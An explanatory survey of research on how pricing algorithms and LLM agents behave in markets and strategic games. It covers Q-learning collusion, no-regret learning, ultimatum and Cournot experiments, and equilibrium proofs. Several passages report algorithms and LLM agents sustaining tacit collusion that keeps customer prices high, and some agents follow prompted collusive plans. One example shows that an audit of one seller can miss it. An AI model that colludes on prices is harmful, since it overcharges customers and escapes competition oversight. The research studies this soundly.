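In the two-seller logit market, a seller can secure a profit of about 0.07 per round even if its rival always prices at cost ($1). If neither seller ever prices below cost, the theorem therefore allows both to charge the same price anywhere from about $1.15 to the monopoly price, and at some prices above it. It also allows them to charge different prices or take turns being cheaper. Sufficiently patient sellers could keep charging less than the competitive price of $1.47 because each expects to be punished for raising its price.

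Because the theorem allows almost any outcome to last, forecasters often take the shortcut of assuming that the sellers will find the equilibrium that is best for both, which here means a price of $1.92. But the patient LLM agents of Keppo and colleagues stayed below that price, and Q-learning algorithms usually do too.

### When sellers cannot watch each other

The forecast narrows if sellers have trouble seeing each other's prices. Suppose a seller notices an undercut with probability ρ in each round, and the undercutter carries on until then. Holding is now worthwhile when

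δρ/(1 − δ) ≥ (D − H)/(H − N)

With ρ = 1, this is the same condition as before. For two sellers at the monopoly price, the threshold for δ rises from 0.39 to 0.56 when ρ falls to one half, and to 0.87 when it falls to one tenth. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 can hold the monopoly price if they see every undercut, but if they notice only one in ten, they can hold $1.60 but not $1.70.

This calculation leaves out false alarms. A seller that sees only its own sales can't tell whether a bad month came from a rival's secret discount or from weak demand. In a classic model by Green and Porter, sellers have to punish such slumps anyway, because otherwise secret discounts would be profitable. Price wars then break out occasionally even though nobody has secretly cut prices, and average profits are lower than they would be if sellers could see each other's prices.

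Keppo and colleagues consider the case where only one seller has poor data. That seller cannot reliably detect undercutting, so its threat to punish is a weak deterrent, and both sellers must be more patient to sustain collusion.

Forecasters can often find out from public sources how well sellers can monitor each other. Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon's API lets a seller retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. Suppliers that negotiate discounts privately know far less about each other's prices, so forecasters can rule out more high-price outcomes in their markets.

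### Q-learning

Even with poor monitoring, a range of equilibria usually remains. One way to narrow the range to a single forecast is to specify each seller's learning rule, the procedure that turns past results into its next price. If two such rules run against each other for long enough, they usually settle on a particular outcome, which becomes the forecast.

Q-learning is the learning rule economists have studied most. In Calvano and colleagues' market, each algorithm could choose from 15 prices and kept a record of only the previous round's two prices. That pair of prices was the state, so there were 225 possible states. The algorithm kept a table with one cell for each combination of state and next price, 3,375 in all. Each cell held an estimate, Q, of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and choosing the best prices afterwards.

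In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It looks up the current state and picks the price with the highest Q. With probability ε, it picks a price at random instead. This is exploration, and ε shrinks towards zero over the run.
2. It observes its profit π and the new state.
3. It updates the one cell it has just used: new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (π + δ × highest Q in the new state).

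The learning rate α is the weight given to the latest experience. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the highest value in the new state is 5.20. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the cell's new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 4.94), or about 5.04. The method is slow because it updates only one cell per round and has to visit each cell many times. The rival is also learning, so estimates go out of date while the algorithm is still forming them.

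Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions at each point on a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. They stopped a session when neither algorithm's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took 850,000 rounds on average at the midpoint of the grid. Nobody had programmed the algorithms to cooperate, yet every combination produced the high collusion index reported earlier. But pricing differed considerably between sessions with similar profits. In the combination they examined most closely, both sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In 37% they settled on different constant prices, and in 36% their prices cycled.

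The researchers did not consider high prices alone enough to show collusion, since algorithms that had failed to learn that a price cut was profitable would also charge them. They offered other evidence that the algorithms had learned a collusive strategy. Algorithms without memory, which cannot punish a rival's price cut, earned little more than the competitive profit. In about half the sessions of that closely studied combination, each algorithm's prices were a best response to its rival's final strategy, and the average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2%. Finally, when the researchers forced one trained algorithm to undercut its rival for a single round, the rival cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. The researchers read this as punishment followed by forgiveness.

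### Strategy, or too little exploration?

Abada and Lambin doubted this reading, arguing that apparent collusion can result from too little exploration. Random experiments become rare as training goes on, so an algorithm may never learn that a different way of undercutting would be profitable.

In the most thorough test so far, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms in the same market, switched learning off, and examined the learned Q-tables. They found the well-known pattern: after a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 30 cents from about $1.78, and both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs. The one-round cut lost money in 92% of pairs.

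They then forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level for a round. In 960 pairs, the rival again cut its price, and prices recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had found this earlier. This result doesn't rule out a trigger strategy, which may punish any departure from the agreed price. But in 914 pairs, the two tables led back to the same price pattern from all 225 states, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. The recovery is therefore weak evidence about whether the price cut was a punishment.

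Two further tests are harder to reconcile with a punishment strategy. In the first, each trained algorithm played against a hand-written grim trigger player that began by cooperating, and 77% of the algorithms undercut it within four rounds and lost its cooperation for good. The second calculated the most profitable long-run plan against each algorithm's training partner, and that plan earned 17.5% more on average than the learned behaviour. The algorithms' reactions made it unprofitable to undercut once and then return to the old price, but they didn't deter a seller that could plan several rounds ahead.

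That seems to contradict the 0.2% loss in the original study and Calvano and colleagues' conclusion that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit the trained algorithms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the original test considered only one-step departures, but Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response, so the disagreement may not be only about definitions. The gain fell to 10.4% in pairs trained under the original stopping rule, but there were only five such pairs.

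It is also unclear whether more exploration would lower prices. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied learners that have no memory and update only their profit estimate for the price they just charged. When one seller discovers that undercutting is profitable, the other soon does too. Both then earn little at the low price and lower their estimate for it, while their estimate for the high price stays unchanged. They therefore drift back to the high price together, without either punishing the other. In their model, this cooperation survives only if the exploration rate is high enough.

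In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023), two firms choose how much their Q-learning algorithms explore. In every equilibrium of that choice, both firms earn more than the competitive profit, and in simulations they tend to explore more than would maximize their joint profit. So if too little exploration explains these high profits, firms will not necessarily correct it out of self-interest.

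The feedback an algorithm gets from each round may matter more than how often it experiments. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted Q-learners reached the competitive price when, after each round, they updated their estimates for every price using what that price would have earned. When they updated only the estimate for the price they had charged, prices stayed high.

Both sides of the dispute find that Q-learning algorithms trained together reach high prices, so it hardly affects a forecast of the price level in an undisturbed market. It matters a great deal for forecasting what happens after a change. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched their finished algorithms with partners from other training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had tried the same with learning still switched on. Their collusion index dropped from 85% to about 20%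 and took tens of thousands of rounds to partly recover. A new competitor, or a rival that retrains its software, could therefore bring prices down for a long time.

The price index also depends on the number of available prices. With the same amount of training, it fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. Pricing in whole cents would mean 55 prices over the range these studies use. A forecast based on the original 15 would probably be too high for a market like that, unless the algorithms trained for longer.

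### Why the type of regret matters

Results for Q-learning depend on many settings, but another line of research starts from a guarantee that many algorithms share. A seller's regret is the extra profit that some simple alternative strategy would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the rival does.

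The guarantee depends on which alternatives the seller's record is compared with. External regret compares it with charging a single fixed price for the whole period. Swap regret also compares it with rules such as "whenever I charged 90 cents, charge 89 instead". This difference determines whether high prices can last.

Suppose two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to supply, customers pay up to $1, and the cheaper seller serves everybody. The sellers always happen to charge the same price, which varies at random between $0.37 and $1. The probability that the price is at least p is 0.37/p. Customers pay about $0.74 on average, and each seller earns half, $0.37.

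A seller that switched to a fixed price p would win the market whenever the common price was higher and earn p × 0.37/p, which is again $0.37. No fixed price would have done better, so external regret is zero. But in the rounds when both charged 90 cents, charging 89 would have won every customer and nearly doubled the seller's profit. Swap regret is therefore large, and an algorithm that reduces it will push the price down.

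Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, turn this into a set of theorems for markets with identical products and equal costs:

- For any demand curve that does not rise with price, some pairs of sellers without external regret can sustain high prices.
- Two sellers without swap regret cannot. Each ends up earning at most the margin of a single price step.
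- A seller without swap regret can still end up in a high-price market if its rival satisfies only the weaker guarantee.
- With three or more sellers, two without swap regret are enough to bring the price down.

They also show that the maximum earnings of sellers without external regret fall exponentially as the number of sellers grows. In their calculations, these earnings become negligible with more than five sellers.

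A forecaster who knows that both sellers avoid swap regret can therefore predict a competitive price in this kind of market. If the forecaster knows only that they avoid external regret, a wide range of prices remains possible, much as under the folk theorem. The theorem for external regret shows that suitable algorithms exist, but not whether a particular product on the market uses one.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) narrows the range of likely outcomes for mean-based algorithms, a large family that includes many standard no-regret methods. These algorithms almost never choose a price that has clearly done worse than another against the rival's average past behaviour. If both sellers use one in a market with identical products, prices converge to the competitive level.

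### What standard learners do, and how long they take

Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard learning algorithms in 28 markets, pairing each algorithm with every other and with a copy of itself. They ran each market ten times for 10 million rounds. The products were identical and cost 0.10 per unit to supply, customers paid up to 0.36, and sellers chose from 21 prices in between. In 25 of the 28 markets, the price ended at one of the three lowest options, where the one-shot equilibria lie.

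Theory guaranteed this result for only some of the pairs. Exp3, for example, is guaranteed only to have low external regret, yet two Exp3 agents became competitive when they played each other. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that maximises total profit over time, might have been expected to keep prices high, but two PPO agents became competitive too. Knowing that an agent maximises long-run profit is evidently not enough to predict high prices.

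The clearest exception was UCB, an algorithm that scores each price by its average profit so far plus a bonus if it has rarely tried that price. When two copies of UCB competed, the price stayed at 0.343, close to the maximum. The price ended at 0.166 when UCB competed against PPO, and at 0.219 when PPO competed against an algorithm called weighted fictitious play.

These are not equilibria of the one-shot game. A player's deviation gain is the most it could gain if it alone switched strategy. In the UCB market, the two sellers' deviation gains added up to 83% of the monopoly profit. UCB assumes that each price has a stable average profit, which is false when a rival is learning too. UCB's lack of randomness probably contributes as well. Hansen and colleagues showed in 2021 that two identical algorithms of this kind can experiment in step, so neither ever gets data on what it would earn by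 undercutting the other.

The algorithms that became competitive took very different amounts of time to do so. Some use the rival's price to work out what every possible price would have earned, which economists call full information. The others learn only from what the price they charged earned.

| Learners in the market | Rounds until the price settled at the competitive level | Time if sellers reprice every hour |
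| --- | --- | --- |
| **Two with full information** | Up to 10,000 | About 14 months or less |
| **One with full information** | 50,000 (median) | 6 years |
| **None with full information** | 640,000 (median), several million in the slowest cases | 73 years (median) |

When sellers' algorithms learn only from their own sales, prices eventually settle at the competitive level, but few markets stay the same for the 73 years this takes. The competitive price is a poor forecast of next year's prices, which are higher and more erratic while the algorithms are still learning. During this phase, a competitor that adapts faster can profit by undercutting, as some of Bichler and colleagues' LLM agents did.

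### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that competent sellers can keep prices high without fearing retaliation, contrary to what the trigger strategy and the usual reading of Calvano's results assume. In their model, one seller installs a no-regret algorithm, and a second seller enters later and looks for a profitable way to price against it. The second seller may be restricted to drawing its price from a fixed distribution in every round, without looking at the first seller's prices, so it cannot threaten to retaliate. Both sellers still earn a substantial fraction of the monopoly profit, provided the second does at least as well as it would by pricing at random.

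The earlier example with the $1 product shows how this can happen. Suppose the second seller draws its prices from the same distribution as before, between $0.37 and $1, but independently of its rival. Any price in that range then earns the first seller about $0.37 on average. By shifting its distribution slightly, the second seller can make a price just under $1 the first seller's most profitable reply, and the learning algorithm will find it. From then on, the second seller is cheaper in about 63% of rounds, and the first seller makes the sale in the rest, at nearly $1. Each earns about $0.37 per round, and customers pay $0.74 on average for a product that costs nothing to supply.

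If the first seller's algorithm also avoids swap regret, there is a fixed price distribution for the second seller that makes the pair a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, so neither firm would gain by replacing its software. This doesn't contradict the theorem about two sellers without swap regret, because the second seller has high swap regret. Against the prices near $1 that its rival charged, it would have earned more by charging 98 cents every time. It has good reason not to do so, because the learning algorithm would respond by cutting its own price.

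The first seller's algorithm contains no instruction to punish, and it would adapt in the same way to any change in the market. One could still call this a threat, since the second seller refrains from undercutting further because of how its rival would react. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues emphasize commitment instead. A firm that installs an algorithm and leaves it running shows its competitors how it will respond, even if it doesn't mean to.

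This poses a problem for competition law because there is no deal to find and no retaliation. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the traditional approach in the United States as banning backroom deals and expecting fair prices to follow.

Hartline, Long and Zhang have proposed testing for swap regret instead. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that an auditor can estimate it from a seller's data, and that the test would expose both badly designed algorithms and ones that have learned a collusive strategy such as tit-for-tat. In the $1 market, the second seller would fail the test but the first would pass, so an authority that audited only the first would find nothing wrong while customers kept paying 74 cents.

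## Correcting for known departures from equilibrium

Equilibrium forecasts assume that players pursue the payoffs written into the game and correctly anticipate each other. Laboratory experiments show that people often do neither. Economists have therefore built behavioural models, which change one or two assumptions of equilibrium analysis to fit the choices people make. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a forecaster might hope that the same corrections work for LLM agents.

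### Three games in which people depart from equilibrium

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing. This is Rubinstein's bargaining game with only one offer. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the proposer offers nothing or the smallest possible amount.

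People offer much more in the ultimatum game than the equilibrium predicts. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined the results of 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that most responders reject offers of 20% or less. When the sum is larger, proposers offer a smaller share and responders reject fewer offers. These results contradict the assumption that players care only about money.

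A proposer who offers 40% may be generous or may only fear rejection. The dictator game separates the two motives by removing the responder's right to refuse. In Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, dictators still gave 28% on average, though more than a third gave nothing. So both motives seem to matter.

In the guessing game, also called the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If everybody realises this, no guess above 44 makes sense either, and repeating the argument leads to the only equilibrium, where everybody picks 0. When Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people, the average first guess was about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22. Two thirds of that average is about 25, so a player who picked 0 would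 have lost.

Equilibrium analysis fails in the guessing game because players don't anticipate each other correctly. They aren't necessarily bad at reasoning, since picking 0 is a mistake if others don't. People reason further ahead when they know that their opponents are fully rational computer programs.

The centipede game has two players, A and B, who take turns. The player whose turn it is can take the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles both piles. McKelvey and Palfrey ran this four-move version in 1992:

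| Move | Player | Taker gets | Other player gets | Took the money, of those who reached this move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | A | $0.40 | $0.10 | 7% |
| **2** | B | $0.80 | $0.20 | 38% |
| **3** | A | $1.60 | $0.40 | 65% |
| **4** | B | $3.20 | $0.80 | 75% |

If B passes at move 4, A gets $6.40 and B gets $1.60. B should therefore take at move 4, so A should take at move 3, and so on back to the start. In equilibrium, A takes 40 cents immediately, but only 7% of players did. Passing was also the better choice, given how the others played. If A passed at move 1 and planned to take at move 3, A could expect 0.38 × $0.20 + 0.62 × $1.60, or about $1.07.

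The equilibrium argument assumes that all players will be selfish and rational at every later move, and that they all expect this of each other. A quarter of the players who reached the last move gave up $1.60 by passing. A few such players are enough to make passing worthwhile for selfish players earlier in the game.

### Three repairs

The best-known correction for the ultimatum game changes what players want. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones who get less. If a player earns x and the other player earns y, the player's utility is

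U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0)

where a is the weight on envy and b the weight on guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than a.

A responder who accepts a share s below one half gets utility s − a(1 − 2s), and one who refuses gets 0. The responder therefore rejects any share below a/(1 + 2a). This threshold is one quarter when a = 0.5, one third when a = 1, and always less than one half.

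Fehr and Schmidt's calibration gives 30% of people an envy weight of 0, 30% a weight of 0.5, 30% a weight of 1, and 10% a weight of 4. If a selfish proposer knows these figures, he can work out what each offer would earn him. 60% of responders would accept an offer of 25%, which earns the proposer 45% of the sum on average. 90% would accept one third, which earns him 60%, and all would accept 44%, which earns him 56%. The selfish proposer offers a third because enough responders are envious and would reject less.

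The same model predicts selfish outcomes in some competitive markets. Fehr and Schmidt show that a single selfish player can sometimes lead many players who strongly dislike inequality to act selfishly too. A responder who refuses a bad offer cannot prevent the inequality if somebody else accepts it. When forecasting how people will behave, correcting for their dislike of inequality therefore matters more for a deal between two parties than for prices among many competitors.

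Level-k reasoning changes the players' beliefs instead. A level-0 player acts without thinking about the others, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the guessing game, level-0 players guess 50 on average, so a level-k player guesses

50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which is 33 for level 1 and 22 for level 2, where Nagel's clusters were. A group with 30% of its players at level 0, 40% at level 1 and 30% at level 2 would have an average guess of 35, close to the observed 37.

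A level-k forecast of the two-seller pricing game uses the iterated best responses calculated earlier but stops before they reach equilibrium. If a level-0 seller charges the monopoly price, a level-1 seller charges $1.66, and each higher level charges a little less. Two level-1 sellers would both charge 19 cents more than the competitive price without colluding. The forecast depends heavily on how the analyst assumes a level-0 player behaves, which is easy to predict in the guessing game but much harder in a market.

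The third repair allows for mistakes. In a quantal response model, better actions are more likely, but no action is certain. The usual formula is

P(action) = exp(λ × u(action)) ÷ Σ exp(λ × u(alternative))

where u is the expected payoff and the sum runs over all available actions. It has the same form as the logit demand formula, with actions in place of products. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player approaches a best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, players calculate their expected payoffs correctly, allowing for everybody else's mistakes.

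We can estimate λ from the last move of the centipede game, where taking is worth $1.60 more than passing. At that move 75% of players took, so λ = ln(3)/1.60, or about 0.69 per dollar. If we work backwards with this value, the model predicts that 40% of players take at move 3, 33% at move 2 and 34% at move 1. The observed figures were 65%, 38% and 7%. Unlike the equilibrium, the model correctly predicts that most players pass at the first two moves, but it understates how steeply taking increases during the game. Fitting λ to all four moves would spread the errors more evenly, but adjusting one parameter could not remove them.

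### Language models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six language models play the ultimatum game for sums from $10 to $10,000. The prompts varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the opponent was a person or another AI. As a responder, each model stated the lowest share it would accept. The last column below converts the average answer into an envy weight, using Fehr and Schmidt's threshold:

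| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Implied envy weight a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 23% | 12% | 0.15 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 32B** | 33% | 16% | 0.25 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 44% | 10% | 0.12 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 62% | 47% | 7.1 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 68% | 36% | 1.3 |

GPT-5 mini's offers are close to the selfish equilibrium, and some of the other models make offers much like people's. The last two models offer more than half on average, which people almost never do. Inequality aversion cannot explain such offers with any permitted weights, because giving away more than half costs the proposer money and leaves it with less than the other player.

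Offers differed greatly between conditions, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92% of $10 when it played for itself, but about 20% when it advised a person. When the opponent was human, DeepSeek's offers were 27 percentage points higher and Gemma's were 24 points lower. Four of the models offered a smaller share when the sum was larger, as people do, while Gemma offered a larger share and GPT-5 mini offered about the same share.

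Each model was nevertheless fairly consistent within a condition. For all of the six except Mistral and GPT-5 mini, the sum, the role and the type of opponent together explained between 84% and 94% of the variation in offers.

The models' written explanations often describe a generous offer as the safest way to avoid rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 of $10 and give $9 to the other AI. In a later version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the over-generous offers reflect this risk and not altruism. If so, the offers result from a mistaken belief about the opponent, and the correction should be made to beliefs instead of payoffs. But Araujo and Uhlig also warn that a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of how it arrived at its offer.

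The dictator game offers a better test, since the recipient cannot refuse, and an agent that gives only to avoid rejection should therefore give less than in the ultimatum game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games with ten models and sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Only five of the models offered more in the ultimatum game: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the largest sum), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five gave more in the dictator game.

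No choice of a and b produces that second pattern. A proposer with a guilt weight above 0.5 gives half in both games. A proposer with a lower weight gives nothing as a dictator, so it cannot give less in the ultimatum game.

The prompts may be partly responsible. Polachek and colleagues told the models to respond as if they were human and to answer with a number only, which leaves little room for reasoning in models that don't reason before they answer. They also included a hint that the lowest offer earns the most if the responder cares only about money. They took this wording from an experiment in India, where human proposers offered only 19% on average, whereas GPT-5.1 offered 45% when given the same hint.

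That is six times the average offer of GPT-5 mini in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, although both models come from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The two studies used different prompts as well as different models, so they do not show which difference mattered more. A forecaster who had used the offers in one study to predict those in the other would have been badly wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 28%, GPT-4 23% and GPT-4o 34%, so successive OpenAI models did not move steadily towards equilibrium either.

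Near-equilibrium play can be bad for the principal. A person with an envy weight of 1 would reject GPT-5 mini's average offer, leaving the principal with nothing.

### Beliefs, roles and randomness

Language models seem to do better than people in the guessing game with many players. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the models tested picked lower numbers than people do and adapted to how sophisticated their opponents were. But the models failed in the two-player version, where 0 can never lose because the lower number always wins. A level of reasoning estimated from the many-player game would not have predicted that mistake.

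Forming correct beliefs is harder when many agents depend on each other. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 50 GPT-5 agents a product that becomes more valuable as more of them join, and asked each to predict how many would join at a given price. In equilibrium, all the agents make the same correct prediction, but in the experiment their predictions stayed scattered. They were too low at low prices, where nearly every agent should join, and too high at high prices, where hardly any should. Level-k reasoning from a middling first guess would produce this pattern. Ordinary noise would look similar, though, because a prediction cannot be too high when the right answer is all 50 agents.

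Predictions came closer to equilibrium when the agents saw a longer history of steadily rising or falling prices, but not when the prices had moved back and forth. In equilibrium theory, past rounds of this game are irrelevant, so the forecaster has to learn such effects from the agents' behavior.

An assigned role can outweigh the payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four small open models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of them, the payoffs favoured an equilibrium in which the industrialist pollutes and nobody objects. Agents given a description of their role's motives almost never reached this equilibrium, even when they could see the full payoff table. When the researchers removed the descriptions and showed the payoffs, the two Qwen models reached it in 65% to 90% of cases,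 but the Llama and Mistral models still did not.

In the scenarios where clean production was the equilibrium, removing the descriptions reduced the larger Qwen model's success from 96% to 17%, so the change did not simply make the agents more rational. A firm that tells its agent to act as a "tough but fair buyer" may therefore change the outcome in a direction that cannot be predicted from the payoffs.

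In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. This game has the same structure as the two-price pricing table, with holding the price as cooperation and undercutting as defection. They multiplied every payoff by 0.1, 1 or 10, which does not change the equilibrium, but the agents' cooperation changed with the size of the payoffs. It also differed between English and Vietnamese prompts.

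Quantal response can account for an effect of payoff size. In the baseline game, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 more than cooperating in that round. With λ = 0.5, a player who looked only at the current round would defect 88% of the time, but only 55% of the time if all payoffs were a tenth as large. Quantal response has no term for the language of the prompt, so a forecaster would have to estimate λ separately for each language.

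Some games have no equilibrium in which each player chooses a fixed action. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with equal probability for each option. Language models asked to choose at random tend to favour certain options, and an opponent who notices can exploit this. Against a player who chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, always playing paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%. A competitor could similarly undercut a pricing agent that favours round numbers.

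Silva found in 2024 that language models handled such games much better when they could run code and the prompt encouraged them to do so. They did well in the standard textbook versions but worse when he altered the games slightly. An agent's ability to randomise properly therefore depends partly on whether its principal has given it a random number generator. The temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word, is no substitute for one. It also cannot serve as an estimate of λ, because it acts on words, not payoffs.

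### Cooperation in a quantity game

In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities instead of prices, and the price falls as total output rises. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a version with two agents, each earning its own quantity times (15 − total quantity). In the one-round equilibrium, both produce 5 and earn 25. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns 28.1, but either could then earn 31.6 by producing 5.625 while the other stays at 3.75.

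The agents, copies of Google's Gemini Pro, each started by producing a quantity of 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75. When the researchers made one agent produce 5.625, the other raised its quantity to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first had cut back sharply. Cooperation faded near the end of the game, and in the last round an agent played its best response.

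Both agents knew how many rounds there were, so the reasoning from the centipede game applies. Neither should cooperate in the last round, so neither should in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Instead, the agents cooperated early and defected near the end, much as people do in the centipede game.

Yao and colleagues describe this with a weight θ that each agent puts on its rival's profit, and θ can be calculated from the quantities produced. An agent that produces 4 when its rival produces 5 behaves as if θ were (15 − 2 × 4 − 5)/5 = 0.4. But θ changed during play, rising from 0 to 1 within five rounds, dropping to 0 when the rival stopped cooperating, and falling again at the end. The researchers derived rules for these changes from the agents' explanations and the same runs that the rules are meant to explain, so the rules describe those runs and still need to be tested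 on new ones.

The prompts had a large influence. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round converged to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told only to maximise their total profit over several rounds changed their quantities slowly and cautiously. Yao and colleagues obtained cooperation by adding to the prompt that the game was not zero-sum. In a related game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, the prompt said that everyone gains if all bids fall together, and instructed the agent to signal cooperation and punish exploitation. Success in that game shows that the agents can carry out a collusive plan they are given, but not that they would think of one themselves.

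Cooperation also broke down when agents could see only the total quantity, not each rival's choice, even though the total is all an agent needs to calculate its profit. When one agent valued the product much more than the other, both went back to playing best responses.

### A proof that agents can come close to equilibrium

Despite these failures, equilibrium may still be a reasonable starting point for LLM agents. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents can approach a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game without special training, even if they don't always choose the best action.

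Each agent in the proof has a list of strategies that its opponent might be using, with a probability for each. In every round it does three things:

1. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using what the opponent has done so far.
2. It draws one strategy from the list at random, according to these probabilities.
3. It plays a best response to the strategy it has drawn.

Sampling a belief in this way is less demanding than working out the best action against all the possibilities at once, and Kang argues that it is closer to how language models behave. The agent loses some expected payoff while it is uncertain. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this loss, judged by the agent's own beliefs, is at most one minus the sum of the squared probabilities it gives to the possible strategies. An agent that gives one strategy 90% and another 10% loses at most 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. At 99% and 1%,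 the limit is about 0.02.

The loss disappears as the agents learn. Under the theorem, with probability one, play eventually stays as close as desired to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. Kang extends the result to agents that have to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The game continues indefinitely, and everybody sees every action.
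- The opponent's true strategy is on the agent's list.
- Over time, the agent rules out every strategy that would call for a different response.
- The agent carries out the plan it has chosen.
- The game is not one like rock-paper-scissors, where equilibrium requires randomising.

Kang tested the idea with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about sales promotions. He compared the sampling procedure with two simpler ones: asking the model directly for an action, and asking it to predict the opponent's next action before choosing its own. In rounds 190 to 200, nearly all agents played actions that fit some equilibrium, whichever procedure they used. The only exception was in a game about product quality, where agents asked directly for an action never played one that fit an equilibrium.

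In a harder test, the prompt described a particular cooperative equilibrium and told agents to expect their opponent to follow it. Agents using the sampling procedure followed it 99.5% to 100% of the time, while those using the simpler procedures never did. When agents had to learn their own payoffs, those using the sampling procedure still followed it 73% to 79% of the time, compared with at most 15% for the others.

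Much of this success comes from a program outside the model. The model picks the opponent's likely strategy from a short list, and the program simulates the possible replies and selects the most profitable one. A deployed agent without such a program is more like the two simpler procedures. The experiment therefore supports predicting cooperation from agents built this way much more than from a language model with an ordinary prompt.

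The theorem is mostly compatible with the failures, because they occurred where its assumptions do not hold. The ultimatum game gives an agent no history to learn from. Yao and colleagues' agents knew when their game would end, and cooperation broke down when they could no longer see each other's actions. Agents that follow an assigned role even when it lowers their payoffs are not playing best responses.

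The Cournot quantities that contradict equilibrium in a ten-round game can be an equilibrium outcome in a game without a known end, and most real markets have no announced last round. By the trigger-strategy condition from the previous section, two sellers can keep producing 3.75 each if their discount factor is at least (31.6 − 28.1)/(31.6 − 25), or about 0.53.

The assumption that the opponent's strategy is on the list is doubtful for deployed agents. A competitor may change its prompt or switch to a new model mid-game, and an agent that has already ruled out the new behaviour will keep responding to the old one. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the agents take to approach an equilibrium and does not determine which one they approach. For patient sellers, the folk theorem still allows almost any price.

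### What can be estimated once

Corrections for how people behave are the safest to reuse, and they matter whenever an agent faces a human. An LLM proposer dealing with people can rely on most of them rejecting offers of 20% or less. But inequality-aversion weights measured in one game predict average behaviour in other games better than they predict what a particular person will do. Levels of reasoning transfer even less well. Georganas, Healy and Weber estimated people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between a person's level in one family and their level in the other.

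For LLM agents, the estimates are specific to a combination of model, prompt, role and opponent. An envy weight for Llama 3.3 as an adviser is weak evidence of how Llama 3.3 will play for itself. A level or a value of λ may change when the principal adds a tool, translates the prompt or shows the agent a different history. Some directions of change seem more likely to hold across models and games. Yao and colleagues and Huynh and colleagues studied different models and games, and both saw cooperation decline towards a known last round, so a forecaster can reasonably expect the same from other agents that have been cooperating.

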